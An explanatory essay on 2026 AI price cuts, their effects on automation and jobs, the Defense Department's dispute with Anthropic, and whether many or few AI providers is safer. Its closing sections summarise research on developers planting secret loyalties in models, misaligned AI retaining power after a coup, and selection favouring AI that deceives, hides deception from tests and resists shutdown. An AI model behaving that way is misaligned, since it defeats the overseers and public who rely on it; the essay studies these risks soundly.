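OpenAI and Anthropic charge businesses by the token, and the text a model writes (output) usually costs five or six times as much per token as the text a customer sends (input). Both companies cut these prices repeatedly between late July and late September 2026. Luna is OpenAI's cheapest line of models, Terra is its middle line and Sol is for harder work. Most of the dates and input prices below come from Woolf (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, and the Terra prices come from CNA's *OpenAI cuts prices on smaller models as businesses scrutinize AI spend*.

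| Date | Model | Old input price per million tokens | New price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 July | GPT-5.6 Luna | $1.00 | $0.20 |
| 30 July | GPT-5.6 Terra | $2.50 | $2.00 |
| 21 August | GPT-5.6 Sol | $5.00 | $4.00 |
| 22 September | GPT-6 Sol, successor to GPT-5.6 Sol | $4.00 | $2.00 |
| 22 September | GPT-6 Luna, successor to GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.20 | $0.10 |
| 22 September | Claude Opus 5.5, successor to Claude Opus 5 | $5.00 | $4.00 |

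Some cuts don't show up in these prices. A programming agent sends the whole conversation back to the model at every step, so almost all the tokens it uses are repeats, which providers bill at a lower rate. On 1 September Anthropic released Fable 5.1 at the same main prices as its predecessor but cut the rate for repeated text from $1 to $0.25 per million tokens. Woolf estimates that the lower rate made the model 70 to 75 per cent cheaper to use for programming.

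OpenAI credits its July price cuts to efficiency. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) describes how one of its models rewrote some of the software that runs it, which helped cut serving costs by 20 per cent, and ran experiments that made it generate tokens over 15 per cent more efficiently. Together those gains would lower costs by about 30 per cent. OpenAI mentions other improvements without giving figures, but they would have to be very large to explain an 80 per cent price cut.

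Competition probably explains much of the rest. Woolf reads the series of cuts as tit for tat, and points out that at its old price Luna would have looked like worse value than a DeepSeek model in OpenAI's own comparison. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) also names pressure from cheaper Chinese open-weight models, which anyone with suitable hardware can download and run. Yet Roytburg's *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (2026) reports that only 3.6 per cent of businesses on Ramp used open-source or Chinese models in September. A cheap rival can evidently force prices down without winning many customers, as long as customers could switch.

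Ramp's economists also calculate an effective price, which is what businesses paid divided by the tokens they used. Roytburg reports that it fell 41 per cent, from a peak of $1.15 per million tokens in March to $0.68 in early September. From 1 August, OpenAI's effective price fell 38 per cent, to $0.48, and Anthropic's fell 22 per cent, to $0.90.

Part of the fall in the average price comes from customers choosing cheaper models. If a firm uses a $1.60 model for half its tokens and a $0.20 model for the rest, it pays $0.90 on average. If it cuts the $1.60 model's share to 30 per cent, it pays $0.62, although neither model's price has changed. Ramp's data show a shift of this kind in the late summer, when the most advanced models' share of use fell from about 53 to 45 per cent. The dollar levels are also uncertain. Ramp's *How much do AI tokens cost businesses?* put the average for April at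 $0.72, which is hard to reconcile with a peak of $1.15 in March.

### What a finished task costs

Employers care about the price of a finished piece of work, which may not fall when the price of a token does. Mint's *Cutting-edge AI was supposed to get cheaper. It's more expensive than ever* reported in 2025 that a basic question to a chatbot uses between 50 and 500 tokens, while a multi-step agent can use more than a million. If the price per million tokens falls from $10 to $2, a firm that replaces its chatbot with an agent goes from paying half a cent for a 500-token answer to paying $2 for a million-token job, or 400 times as much per request.

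In September 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated that the cost of reaching a given level of performance had fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* explains that Epoch took five tests covering mathematics, science and games, and worked out the cheapest way to reach each score at each date, counting all the tokens a model used. In early 2025, one OpenAI model reached a certain score on a set of hard science questions for $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for $0.0004 a question.

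In Epoch's data, the cost of a given level of performance fell by 66 per cent a quarter when a model first reached that level and by 32 per cent a quarter two years later. Epoch suggests that the first provider to reach a level can charge more until its rivals catch up, but it did not test this. For its estimate, Epoch assumes that customers always switch to the cheapest suitable model, which few do, and some providers may train their models to do well on the tests used.

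Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, used the list prices of thousands of models to build something closer to an ordinary price index. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the price per token for a given level of ability fell by about 40 per cent a year, with a plausible range of 10 to 59 per cent. Individual models hardly got cheaper. The price for a given level of ability fell because better models were released at prices close to those of the models they surpassed.

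Zhu could not tell whether the price of a finished task had risen or fallen. The estimates ranged from large falls to large rises, partly because the token counts came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, so Zhu had to assume that each model had always used the same number of tokens. Zhu withdrew a result for finished tasks that had appeared in an earlier version of the paper.

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different purchases. Work that a model could already do in 2024 almost certainly costs much less now. Bills can still rise because firms now give AI longer jobs, and CNA reported in July that the cost of completing a task was rising as providers moved from flat subscriptions to metered charges. Zhu's index showed no fall between January and July 2026, but it covers only the very start of the price war, and the first cut in the table came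 on 30 July.

### When a lower price changes an adopter's decision

Suppose a task costs $20 in labour. If AI does it, checking the result takes $6.67 worth of someone's time, and there is a 30 per cent chance that a person will have to redo the whole task for $20, which adds $6 on average. The automated task therefore still needs $12.67 of labour, so using AI saves money only if the AI itself costs less than $7.33.

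In general, AI pays when

*p* < *w*(1 − *q*) − *h*,

where *p* is the cost of the AI, *w* the cost of having a person do the task, *q* the chance that a person must redo it and *h* the cost of checking.

If the AI's cost for this task falls from $10 to $5, the employer should switch. If it falls from $1 to $0.20, the employer has already switched and saves another 80 cents. An improvement in quality can matter more than either cut. If the AI's work needed redoing only 10 per cent of the time, the employer would save money by switching at any cost below $11.33, so the $10 AI would need no price cut. The employer would reject even a free AI if its work needed redoing 70 per cent of the time.

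For many office tasks, the AI's cost already seems to be well below the threshold. A post on Redwood Research's blog estimates that leading models cost about 3 per cent as much as a person on tasks of a length at which the models succeed half the time. For the $20 task, that is $0.60. At a 50 per cent failure rate the threshold is $3.33, so the employer would already use AI. Free AI would save another $0.60 a task, whereas halving checking time would save $3.33.

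Price matters more for small tasks that a firm repeats thousands of times. Suppose a simple customer message takes $0.50 of staff time to answer. Nobody checks the AI's reply, but one customer in five still needs a person afterwards. The AI then saves money only if it costs less than $0.40 per message, so a price cut from $1 to $0.20 changes the firm's decision.

Consistent with this example, Ramp reports that customer support teams accounted for 13.3 per cent of the AI spending it could assign to a department in October 2026, up from 0.8 per cent in June. Ramp expects such work to rely on cheaper and faster models. Luna's price fell by 80 per cent over the same period, but Ramp's data do not show whether the price cut caused the increase or whether the support teams employ fewer people.

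Price also matters to firms with very large bills, mostly those that use agents for programming. Roytburg describes companies that now set cheaper models as the default for their staff. But Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* (2026) found that even the top 1 per cent of firms spent less on AI per employee than half an engineer's typical pay. The median firm's bill is about $16 per employee a month, too small for a price cut to decide whether anybody keeps a job.

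### One provider, two or many

Tasks have different price thresholds, so a price cut leads adopters to automate only the additional tasks whose thresholds lie between the old price and the new one. Suppose a simple demand curve, *P* = 100 − *Q*, where *P* is the price of AI per unit of work and *Q* is the number of units automated. The most suitable unit is worth almost 100 to adopters, and each further unit is worth a little less. Supplying a unit costs the provider 20.

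A sole provider that charges everyone the same price has to lower its price on every unit to sell one more. Its extra revenue from another unit is 100 − 2*Q*, which equals the cost of 20 when *Q* is 40. It therefore sells 40 units at 60 each.

If *n* identical providers each decide how much to supply, taking their rivals' supply as given, together they sell 80*n*/(*n* + 1) units. Under perfect competition, there are so many providers that none can keep its price above cost. The table shows the results, with gains in the same units as the price.

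| Providers | Work automated | Price | Providers' profit | Adopters' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 40 | 60 | 1,600 | 800 |
| Two | 53 | 47 | 1,422 | 1,422 |
| Five | 67 | 33 | 889 | 2,222 |
| Perfect competition | 80 | 20 | 0 | 3,200 |

In this model, more providers mean more automation. A second provider adds 13 units, as many as the next three providers together. Most of the money that moves goes from providers to adopters, who pay less for the 40 units they would have automated anyway. If the adopters compete with one another, as the two accounting firms did, they pass much of this gain on to their customers through lower prices. The table leaves out workers, but adopters pay for automation partly to save on wages, so the adopters' gain includes money that workers used to earn.

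The amount of automation also depends on how providers compete. If two providers sell interchangeable models, can serve any number of customers and compete only on price, they will undercut each other until the price falls to cost. Two providers are then enough to automate all 80 units. A shortage of computing power makes this less likely, because a provider without enough chips gains little by attracting customers it can't serve. Hao Yang, head of AI at the software company Splunk, told Higgins of IT Brew that supply limits the industry more than demand does.

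A sole provider might not slow automation at all if it could charge each adopter a different price. It would sell every unit that a buyer valued above 20, which is the same 80 units as under perfect competition, and would keep the whole gain of 3,200. No provider knows its customers well enough to do this, but selling Luna, Terra and Sol at different prices, with private discounts for large buyers, comes closer to it.

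Competition also increases the share of an efficiency gain that reaches customers. If the cost of supplying a unit falls from 20 to 10, a sole provider cuts its price by 5, two competing providers cut theirs by 6.7, and five cut theirs by 8.3. OpenAI may therefore be right that better engineering made its price cuts possible, while competition from its rivals may be why customers received so much of the benefit.

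### What cheaper AI does for workers

For tasks that employers have already automated, cheaper AI can help workers. In the $20 example, automation leaves $12.67 of human work in each task, whatever the AI costs, so the firm would have to sell 58 per cent more to need as much labour as before. If the AI costs $7, the whole task costs $19.67, so the firm can cut its price by less than 2 per cent and will win hardly any new business. If the AI costs $1, the firm can cut its price by nearly a third. A design studio might well sell 58 per cent more at that price, but an accounting firm probably wouldn't, because each client needs only one set of yearly accounts.

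In *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call machines that replace people without saving much money "so-so technologies", and argue that these are the worst for workers. AI that costs only slightly less than a human worker fits this description. Price competition therefore has two opposite effects on the demand for labour. It makes more tasks worth automating, but it also makes products cheaper where automation has already happened, which raises sales and the need for the remaining workers. The size of each effect depends on how many tasks are close to being worth automating, which nobody has measured across the economy.

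Acemoglu and Restrepo also emphasise new tasks, such as programming and radiography, which did not exist before computers and X-ray machines. They estimate that in the United States new tasks roughly made up for the labour that automation displaced between 1947 and 1987, but for only about half of it over the following three decades. Cheap AI could encourage new tasks by making it less expensive to try out an unfamiliar product or service. But unlike earlier machines, AI may also learn the new tasks soon after people do.

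Lower prices also help people who want to work for themselves. A bookkeeper who loses her job at an accounting firm can buy much the same AI as her old employer and offer to do the accounts for a few shops. She could not buy from a provider that sold only expensive contracts to large firms. OpenAI did not lower its subscription prices in July, but its subscribers can now do more with Luna and Terra before they reach their limits. Free users can also use Terra for work tasks. Her advantage may not last, since other former employees can do the same and the shops can try doing their own books.

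Ramp's data suggest that people still direct most business use of AI. Its economists reasoned that if agents worked around the clock by themselves, AI use would hold up at weekends. Freedom Bunker reports that Sunday's share of weekly token use instead fell from 9.8 per cent at the end of 2025 to 6.3 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as Sunday's share of ordinary card payments. That counts against offices running without staff, but it doesn't rule out replacement, because one employee who starts and checks several agents may be doing work that used to occupy a team.

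Cheaper tokens have increased use more than spending. Ramp's customers spent only 1.65 per cent more on AI in October, while the average price fell 21 per cent. If both figures cover the same purchases, the customers used about 29 per cent more tokens. In Freedom Bunker's *It's Very Clear In The Data* (2026), Ramp's co-chief executive, Eric Glyman, suggests that many tasks, possibly including accounting, no longer need a better model. If he is right, further price cuts for those tasks would mostly lower bills.

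### Evidence on jobs

The strongest evidence that AI has already reduced employment concerns young people. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used monthly records covering millions of workers from ADP, a large US payroll company, to track employment after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. They controlled for changes that affected each firm as a whole, such as staff cuts at a firm in trouble. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, meaning those where it could do the most work, had fallen 13 per cent relative to the least exposed. Older workers in the same occupations saw no similar fall, and the losses were concentrated where people used AI to automate work and not just to help with it.

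Their August 2026 update, "No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...", puts the gap at 19 per cent. A relative gap does not show how many jobs have disappeared. The gap would be about 19 per cent if employment in exposed jobs fell from 100 to 81 while employment elsewhere stayed at 100, or if employment in exposed jobs stayed at 100 while employment elsewhere grew from 100 to 123.

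The pattern by age fits the adopter's rule, because checking AI's work takes experience. An employer that automates the $20 task may no longer need the beginner who did it, but it still needs someone senior to spend $6.67 worth of time checking the result. If employers everywhere do this, they may later run short of people who know how to check.

Other causes could produce the same gap. Many exposed jobs, including programming, can also be done from home, and firms may hire fewer beginners because they are harder to train when experienced staff are rarely in the office. Technology companies may also have cut hiring because interest rates rose sharply in 2022, soon after they had hired heavily. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found similar results in 2025 when they left out technology firms and occupations suited to remote work. That weakens both explanations, although leaving out those occupations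 also removes much of the work that AI does best.

Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations about their chatbot use and linked the answers to official records. They found no significant effect on earnings or recorded hours in any of the occupations. The records end in 2024, before firms used agents widely, so the study provides little evidence about the period of the price war.

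None of these studies isolates the effect of provider prices. They compare people by occupation or by use of AI, and in any given month a hospital and a software company can buy the same model at the same list price. The American gap also opened years before the 2026 price cuts, and the August update came too early to reflect most of them. Prices also fell during 2025, but models improved at the same time, and either change could lead an employer to hire fewer beginners.

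To separate the two, researchers would need a price change that reached some employers and not others. One may have occurred in late summer 2026, when OpenAI's effective price fell much faster than Anthropic's. If firms that depended on OpenAI then reduced hiring more than similar firms that depended on Anthropic, price would be a likely reason. The comparison would have to account for firms that use both providers and firms that switched because of the price cuts.

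## Do workers and governments gain from a choice of providers?

The price of AI affects how many people an employer needs, but workers' bargaining power also depends on who chooses the AI, and at work that is usually the employer. Like the teacher whose school runs on Google Workspace, a call-centre agent whose calls are scored by an AI system cannot cancel the contract, because her manager is the customer and makes that decision.

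### A limit on monitoring

Suppose a provider lets call centres use its model to help agents answer customers, but forbids them to score every call and use the scores to decide whom to dismiss. A call centre with 400 agents pays the provider £60 per agent per month. Scoring calls this way would be worth £30 per agent per month to the employer, but each agent would give up £50 a month to avoid it. A rival sells an equally good model at the same price without this restriction.

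If the employer switches, it gains £12,000 a month and the first provider loses £24,000 in revenue. The agents, who had no say, are worse off by the equivalent of £20,000. If the employer already pays both providers, as many firms do, it only has to move the scoring to its other account. A provider that refused to let customers use its model to replace support staff would have the same problem.

A sole provider could keep the limit without losing the customer, as long as the AI was still worth £60 without scoring. But monopoly gives the provider no reason to keep the limit, and it could raise its fee by up to £30 if it allowed scoring.

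The agents lose more from scoring than the employer gains, so both sides would be better off if each agent accepted £40 a month less in return for not being scored. An agent can't make this offer alone, because the employer buys one system for everybody. A union can, though its members would be paying to keep something they already had.

### Where workers can gain

Workers do choose the AI they use for themselves. Someone facing dismissal can ask an assistant whether her employer followed the proper procedure and to draft her appeal. Competition keeps this help cheap and lets her avoid the company that supplies her employer. The gain is modest because the employer holds the personnel records and can buy the same help or better, and good advice doesn't make her harder to replace.

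Unions can bargain over how employers use AI, whichever provider they buy from. In July 2025 members of SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union, ratified a contract with major video game companies after a strike of nearly 11 months, largely over AI. Under the contract, a company that wants to make a digital replica of a performer's voice or movements must tell the performer how it will be used and get consent. Performers can also suspend their consent during a strike, so studios cannot use the replicas to make new material then.

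That last term helps keep strikes effective, because an actor who refused to work would put little pressure on a studio that could go on generating her lines without her. But the union won the term while studios still needed its members, and it binds only the companies that signed. A studio that hires non-union actors or records abroad can ignore it.

### The Defense Department and Anthropic

Governments sign their own contracts, and in 2026 the US Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) used its choice of providers to escape limits Anthropic had placed on military use of its models. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the facts both sides accept.

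US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the company won an agreement with the Department worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms allowed offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI attacks people without human control. Anthropic could not enforce these terms by technical means, because once it had delivered a model, it could not see what the Department asked the model, change it or switch it off.

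In autumn 2025 the Department told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. He also argued that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do in surveillance. Anthropic feared that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Department move to another provider.

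On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that the Department "had many other vendors to choose from" and gave it until the 27th to agree. Otherwise he would label the company a supply chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused. On the 27th President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it.

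#### What the rivals did

The Department could do this partly because other providers had already accepted its terms. Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026) reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed to any lawful use under their existing defence contracts, and that xAI had that week become the second company approved for classified work, after Anthropic. Axios's *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic* (2026) cited sources who said xAI's Grok was unlikely to be an equivalent replacement for Claude.

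Hours after the ban, OpenAI announced a deal for classified work. Its contract permits "all lawful purposes", but OpenAI says in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) that it will not let its models carry out mass domestic surveillance, direct autonomous weapons or make high-stakes automated decisions. OpenAI claims its agreement has more protections than Anthropic's. It has a point on enforcement, because it runs the models on its own cloud with its own filters and security-cleared engineers, whereas Anthropic had only a written promise.

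The wording is weaker, though. The contract forbids the Department to let the models direct autonomous weapons on their own, but only where law, regulation or Department policy requires human control. Senator Warren (2026), a Democrat, pointed out in a letter to Hegseth that no law bans lethal autonomous weapons, so the protection depends mainly on a policy the Department wrote. OpenAI replies that its contract refers to the rules as they stood at signing, so later changes would not loosen it.

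On 2 March OpenAI added a ban on domestic surveillance, including surveillance with personal data bought from commercial sellers. Scientific American reported that the change followed heavy criticism of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, including from inside the company. The ban covers "deliberate" tracking and monitoring, so it does not clearly cover data that a model might collect unintentionally, which was Anthropic's worry.

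OpenAI's staff had more influence here than most workers have over AI. About 70 of them signed an open letter in solidarity with Anthropic, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI strikes deal with Pentagon following Claude blacklisting*. Employees of OpenAI and Google also filed a brief supporting Anthropic in court, according to the docket in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Skilled AI researchers are scarce and rival providers want to hire them, so OpenAI has to care whether they stay. Competition among providers raises the leverage of this small group of workers.

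In May the Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* announced deals with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which by then owned xAI. Warren's letter cites a newspaper report that officials hoped these deals would push Anthropic to drop its limits. The Department has not published the contracts, so outsiders cannot tell what limits the other companies kept, or whether OpenAI's contract still includes its wording from February and March.

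#### How free the choice was

The Department's behaviour suggests that its alternatives were not as good as Hegseth claimed. It kept Claude for a phase-out period of up to six months. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, the Department's lead negotiator emailed Amodei a new draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." In April, according to news reports cited by the court, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Department, began deploying Mythos, a new model that Anthropic was offering for defence against hackers. By early October the Department said it had stopped using Anthropic's products. A provider with a clearly better model can evidently keep some limits for a while, but it loses that power as rivals catch up.

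Consumers also had a choice, and many chose Anthropic. Anthropic said more than a million people signed up for Claude each day of the following week, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). The sign-ups rewarded the company for keeping its limits but put no pressure on the Department, which had already found other suppliers.

It is unclear whether a sole provider would have kept the two limits in place. The government could not have replaced it, but would have had more reason to carry out Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act. Supporters of the Department also dispute that escaping the limits did any harm. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may decline the government's business but that a vendor the military depends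 on should not control lawful uses. On that view, a choice of vendors protects an elected government from private companies.

That argument is strongest for ordinary military decisions. It is weaker for these two limits, because autonomous weapons and AI mass surveillance make a government less dependent on people who might refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues fear losing that dependence.

#### Where the litigation stands

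Hegseth had used two different laws, and two courts reached different results. On 27 August the California court ruled that the Department was free to choose its AI vendor but that the wider penalties were illegal. It found that the government had punished Anthropic for public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment, and had not given it a chance to respond beforehand. The law in that case concerns the risk of sabotage by an adversary, and the court found no sign that Anthropic was one.

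On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold Anthropic's exclusion from the Department's supply chain under a different procurement law. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority did not think this second law required bad intent. The Department only needed to have reason to fear that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation, and the government cited an agency where Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions. The dissenting judge thought the second law, like the first, required malicious intent.

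The majority also concluded that the Department had acted because Anthropic rejected a contract term, not because of the company's views on AI safety, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026). National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the government could now use the law against any American supplier whose restrictions conflict with what it wants to do. A rival considering its own limit would have to weigh losing military work as a subcontractor as well as losing one contract.

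Both rulings were still in force in late November, so the Department could keep Anthropic out of its contracts but could not enforce the wider boycott. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

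### Governments as regulators

A company that dislikes a country's rules can threaten to leave, but the threat is weaker if a rival would stay. In 2021, for example, Australia's parliament was about to pass a law making Google and Facebook pay news publishers. Google, which handled about 95 per cent of Australian searches, said it might withdraw its search engine. Microsoft then publicly backed the law and offered to expand its own search engine, Bing. Google stayed and signed deals with publishers. Facebook, which had no close substitute, blocked news on its site for about a week and restored it after the government agreed to amend the law. The amendments also helped Google, so Microsoft's offer strengthened the government's position but did not get it everything it wanted.

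A government loses the benefit of having rival providers if they oppose a rule together. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. Google, Meta, OpenAI and the trade association TechNet opposed it, and OpenAI warned that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it singled out models by their size and cost without enough regard for how people used them. It is not known how much the lobbying influenced his decision.

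The providers were divided, however. Anthropic wrote that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, and Elon Musk, who then ran xAI, supported it. When one company tells a legislator that a rule is unworkable, she can quote another that is willing to accept it, which she could not do with a sole provider. Trade associations also act jointly against governments in court. TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026) backed Anthropic in its appeal against the Department, so the same lobby that fought a safety law also defended a provider's right to set limits.

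Countries can also compete for AI developers by loosening their rules. In December 2024 the British government proposed letting AI companies train models on copyrighted work unless the owner objected, arguing that developers were choosing to train in countries with clearer or more permissive rules. The EU already had a similar opt-out, and Japan and Singapore had adopted broader copyright exceptions in 2018 and 2021. British writers and musicians protested that they would bear the cost.

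Copyright is easy to undercut because a company can train a model in one country and sell it in another. A rule about what a provider may sell inside a country is harder to escape, since the provider must comply or lose those customers to rivals. Having several providers therefore helps a regulator most when the rule covers local sales, the market is large and the providers disagree about the rule.

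### Countries without their own provider

Most countries buy all their advanced AI from abroad. Competition among suppliers protects them from a high price, and a lower price leaves them more of the gain from automation to tax. Suppose firms in a country replace £10 billion of wages with foreign AI. A sole provider might charge £8 billion, leaving the firms £2 billion of extra profit, while competing providers might charge £2 billion, leaving them £8 billion. If the country taxes wages and profits at 25 per cent, it loses £2.5 billion in tax on wages either way. It recovers £0.5 billion in tax on profits with a sole provider and £2 billion with competing providers.

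Having several suppliers also protects a country if one company fails or decides to stop serving it, but gives much less protection against a decision by the suppliers' home government. Suppose each American supplier has a 5 per cent chance of cutting the country off in a given year, independently of the others, and there is a 2 per cent chance that the US government will stop them all. With one American supplier, the country's chance of losing access is about 6.9 per cent. With two it is about 2.2 per cent, and adding more American suppliers cannot bring it below 2 per cent.

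The US government has shown it is willing to use this kind of power. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule capping how many advanced chips most countries could import, including friendly countries such as Poland and Switzerland. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May, before companies had to comply with it. The following month Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its tax on large digital companies, most of them American, and Canada dropped the tax within days. Competition among those companies didn't help Canada, because the US government was bargaining for all of them at once.

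Adding a Chinese supplier would reduce a country's exposure to Washington but create some exposure to Beijing, and it might displease the United States. Some governments are considering publicly funded models of their own instead.

In all these cases, a choice of providers gives more leverage to whoever signs the contract. When buyers are choosing for themselves, as with a subscriber or a country that wants a lower price, the provider is worse off. When an employer buys AI to monitor its staff, or a state buys it to watch its citizens, the people being monitored are worse off, because the same ability to switch that puts pressure on the provider also lets the buyer avoid limits meant to protect them.

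## Is power over AI safer with many providers or with few?

The US Department of Defense got round Anthropic's limits because other companies could supply it. Having several providers may still protect the public by making it harder for one company, or the officials who control it, to become too powerful to resist. People who mainly fear such a seizure of power usually want several strong providers, while those who mainly fear that AI systems will escape human control often want fewer, because each extra provider is another organisation that could build such a system.

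### The argument from concentration of power

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) starts from the fact that a coup needs soldiers to hold the streets and officials to run the ministries, and fails if enough of them refuse. AI systems that could do this work would remove that obstacle, as long as they obeyed the plotters. A head of government could replace staff with systems loyal to him personally. A developer could train a secret loyalty into its models, so that a system it sold to an army would serve the developer during a coup. Or a provider far ahead of everyone else could keep its best tools for hacking and weapons design to itself.

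The last route needs a large lead. Davidson thinks a small lead could grow quickly once AI does most AI research, because the company in front would have the best researchers working on its next system. *AGI and World Government*, from Forethought, the research organisation where Davidson and Hadshar work, considers whether the first project to build AGI could in effect become a world government. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people at nearly all mental work.

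Rival companies make these plans harder to carry out. A competitor has experts who can test another company's model for hidden loyalties, and it may win customers by publishing what they find. If its own models are about as good, it can also help a government defend itself.

Having many providers protects people better against a provider than against a provider's customer. A president who wants AI soldiers loyal to himself needs only one company to supply them. One company's refusal doesn't bind the others, as Anthropic's dispute with the Department showed. A sole provider's refusal would matter more, though a government determined to seize power could take over the company.

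A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* adds that the plotters would have to trust their AI, because they could not easily use people to check it. If the AI was misaligned, meaning it had aims its makers did not intend, it could keep the power it had seized for them, so a human coup could lead to an AI takeover.

### One Western project or several

Some plans for governing AI would merge the leading American developers or close all but one. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) concludes that this would probably do more harm than good, though nobody should be confident either way.

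A merger would reduce racing among American companies, although regulation could achieve part of that reduction. The merger's effect on the race with China is less clear. If pooling the companies' chips gave the United States a longer lead, it could pause at a dangerous point without falling behind. But China might pool its own chips in response and try harder to steal the American models. Stopping would also be politically difficult for a project founded to beat China.

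Forethought is more confident that a merger would concentrate power, because it would remove the outside experts best able to expose wrongdoing. The merged project would also have less reason to sell its most advanced systems, leaving everyone else with weaker ones. It would be closer to the government, since a president can give one project more attention than several. A law could require the project to license its models to competing companies and forbid it to lobby, but Forethought worries that the project could drop such rules once it was powerful, whereas a company with rivals has to keep selling good products to survive.

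One commenter on a copy of the same analysis, *Should there be just one western AGI project*, compares building an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn that contains some disastrous balls. If each project has an independent 5 per cent chance of disaster, the total chance is 5 per cent with one project, 9.8 per cent with two and 26 per cent with six, even if none of them hurries. The commenter also assumes that destroying is easier than protecting, so a safe AGI built three months before a dangerous one would not help much.

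One of the analysis's authors replied that a single careful company could change what everyone else does. It might find a reliable way to align AI and share it, or show by experiment that the usual training methods produce systems that seek power. It could also prove that careful development is profitable, leaving its rivals no excuse for carelessness. He would prefer five projects, two of which had solved alignment, to one project with a two-in-five chance of solving it. The commenter doubted that companies would give such valuable secrets to competitors.

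Both later became less confident that customers would reward safer systems. This was after several companies released models that lied to users, and people, including the commenter, kept using them. The author still thought two projects were probably better than one, but now thought two were probably better than six.

They also disagreed about theft. The commenter supposed that a thief would have a 50 per cent chance of stealing from one merged project, but only a 33 per cent chance with each of three separate ones, because the thief's effort would be divided. The chance of at least one successful theft would then be 70 per cent (1 − 0.67³). An author answered that the US government could probably give high security to two to five projects, so the chance for each might be far lower than 33 per cent.

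Forethought also suggests a compromise in which one project would carry out only the first and most expensive stage of training, along with safety tests, and many companies would then adapt and sell its models. Customers would keep a choice of sellers, and no American rival could race ahead. But every seller would depend on the same project, much as today's providers depend on TSMC for chips.

### Selection among AI systems

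Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that a good provider cannot protect people if less scrupulous ones can outgrow it. Natural selection can act on any population, living or not, whose members vary, pass traits on to the next generation, and spread more or less depending on those traits. AI systems seem to meet these conditions, because companies build them differently, base new models on old ones, and copy whatever succeeds.

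Hendrycks expects competition to favour AI systems that deceive people, gather power and resist being switched off, while firms that keep a person checking every decision fall behind. In one example, a company tells its AI never to break the law, and another tells its AI never to get caught breaking it. The second system can do everything the first can, and can also commit profitable crimes. It may rarely do so, but it outperforms the first whenever it does.

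Whether selection favours AI systems that disregard the law depends on what their environment rewards. Suppose such systems start with 1 per cent of AI use, and that with each new release their use rises 50 per cent relative to that of other systems. After 12 releases they have 57 per cent of all use. If fines and wary customers instead make their use fall 10 per cent relative to the rest with each release, their share drops to about 0.3 per cent. Farmers similarly bred livestock to be docile by choosing which animals reproduced.

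OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it was more deceptive than earlier models, so providers do sometimes select against deception. However, they can reject only the deception they discover. A system that deceives people without being caught keeps its customers, so testing may favour systems that are better at hiding deception as well as systems that are more honest.

More providers probably mean more variation among AI systems, which gives selection more to act on. Selection would continue with a single provider, because adopters would still give the same model different instructions and copy the ones that made money. But a single provider could impose the same limits on every adopter. Hendrycks describes a company whose well-meaning researchers sell a system so good and cheap that nobody else builds one, so their intentions shape nearly all advanced AI. He thinks this is highly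 improbable.

### A world with nobody in charge

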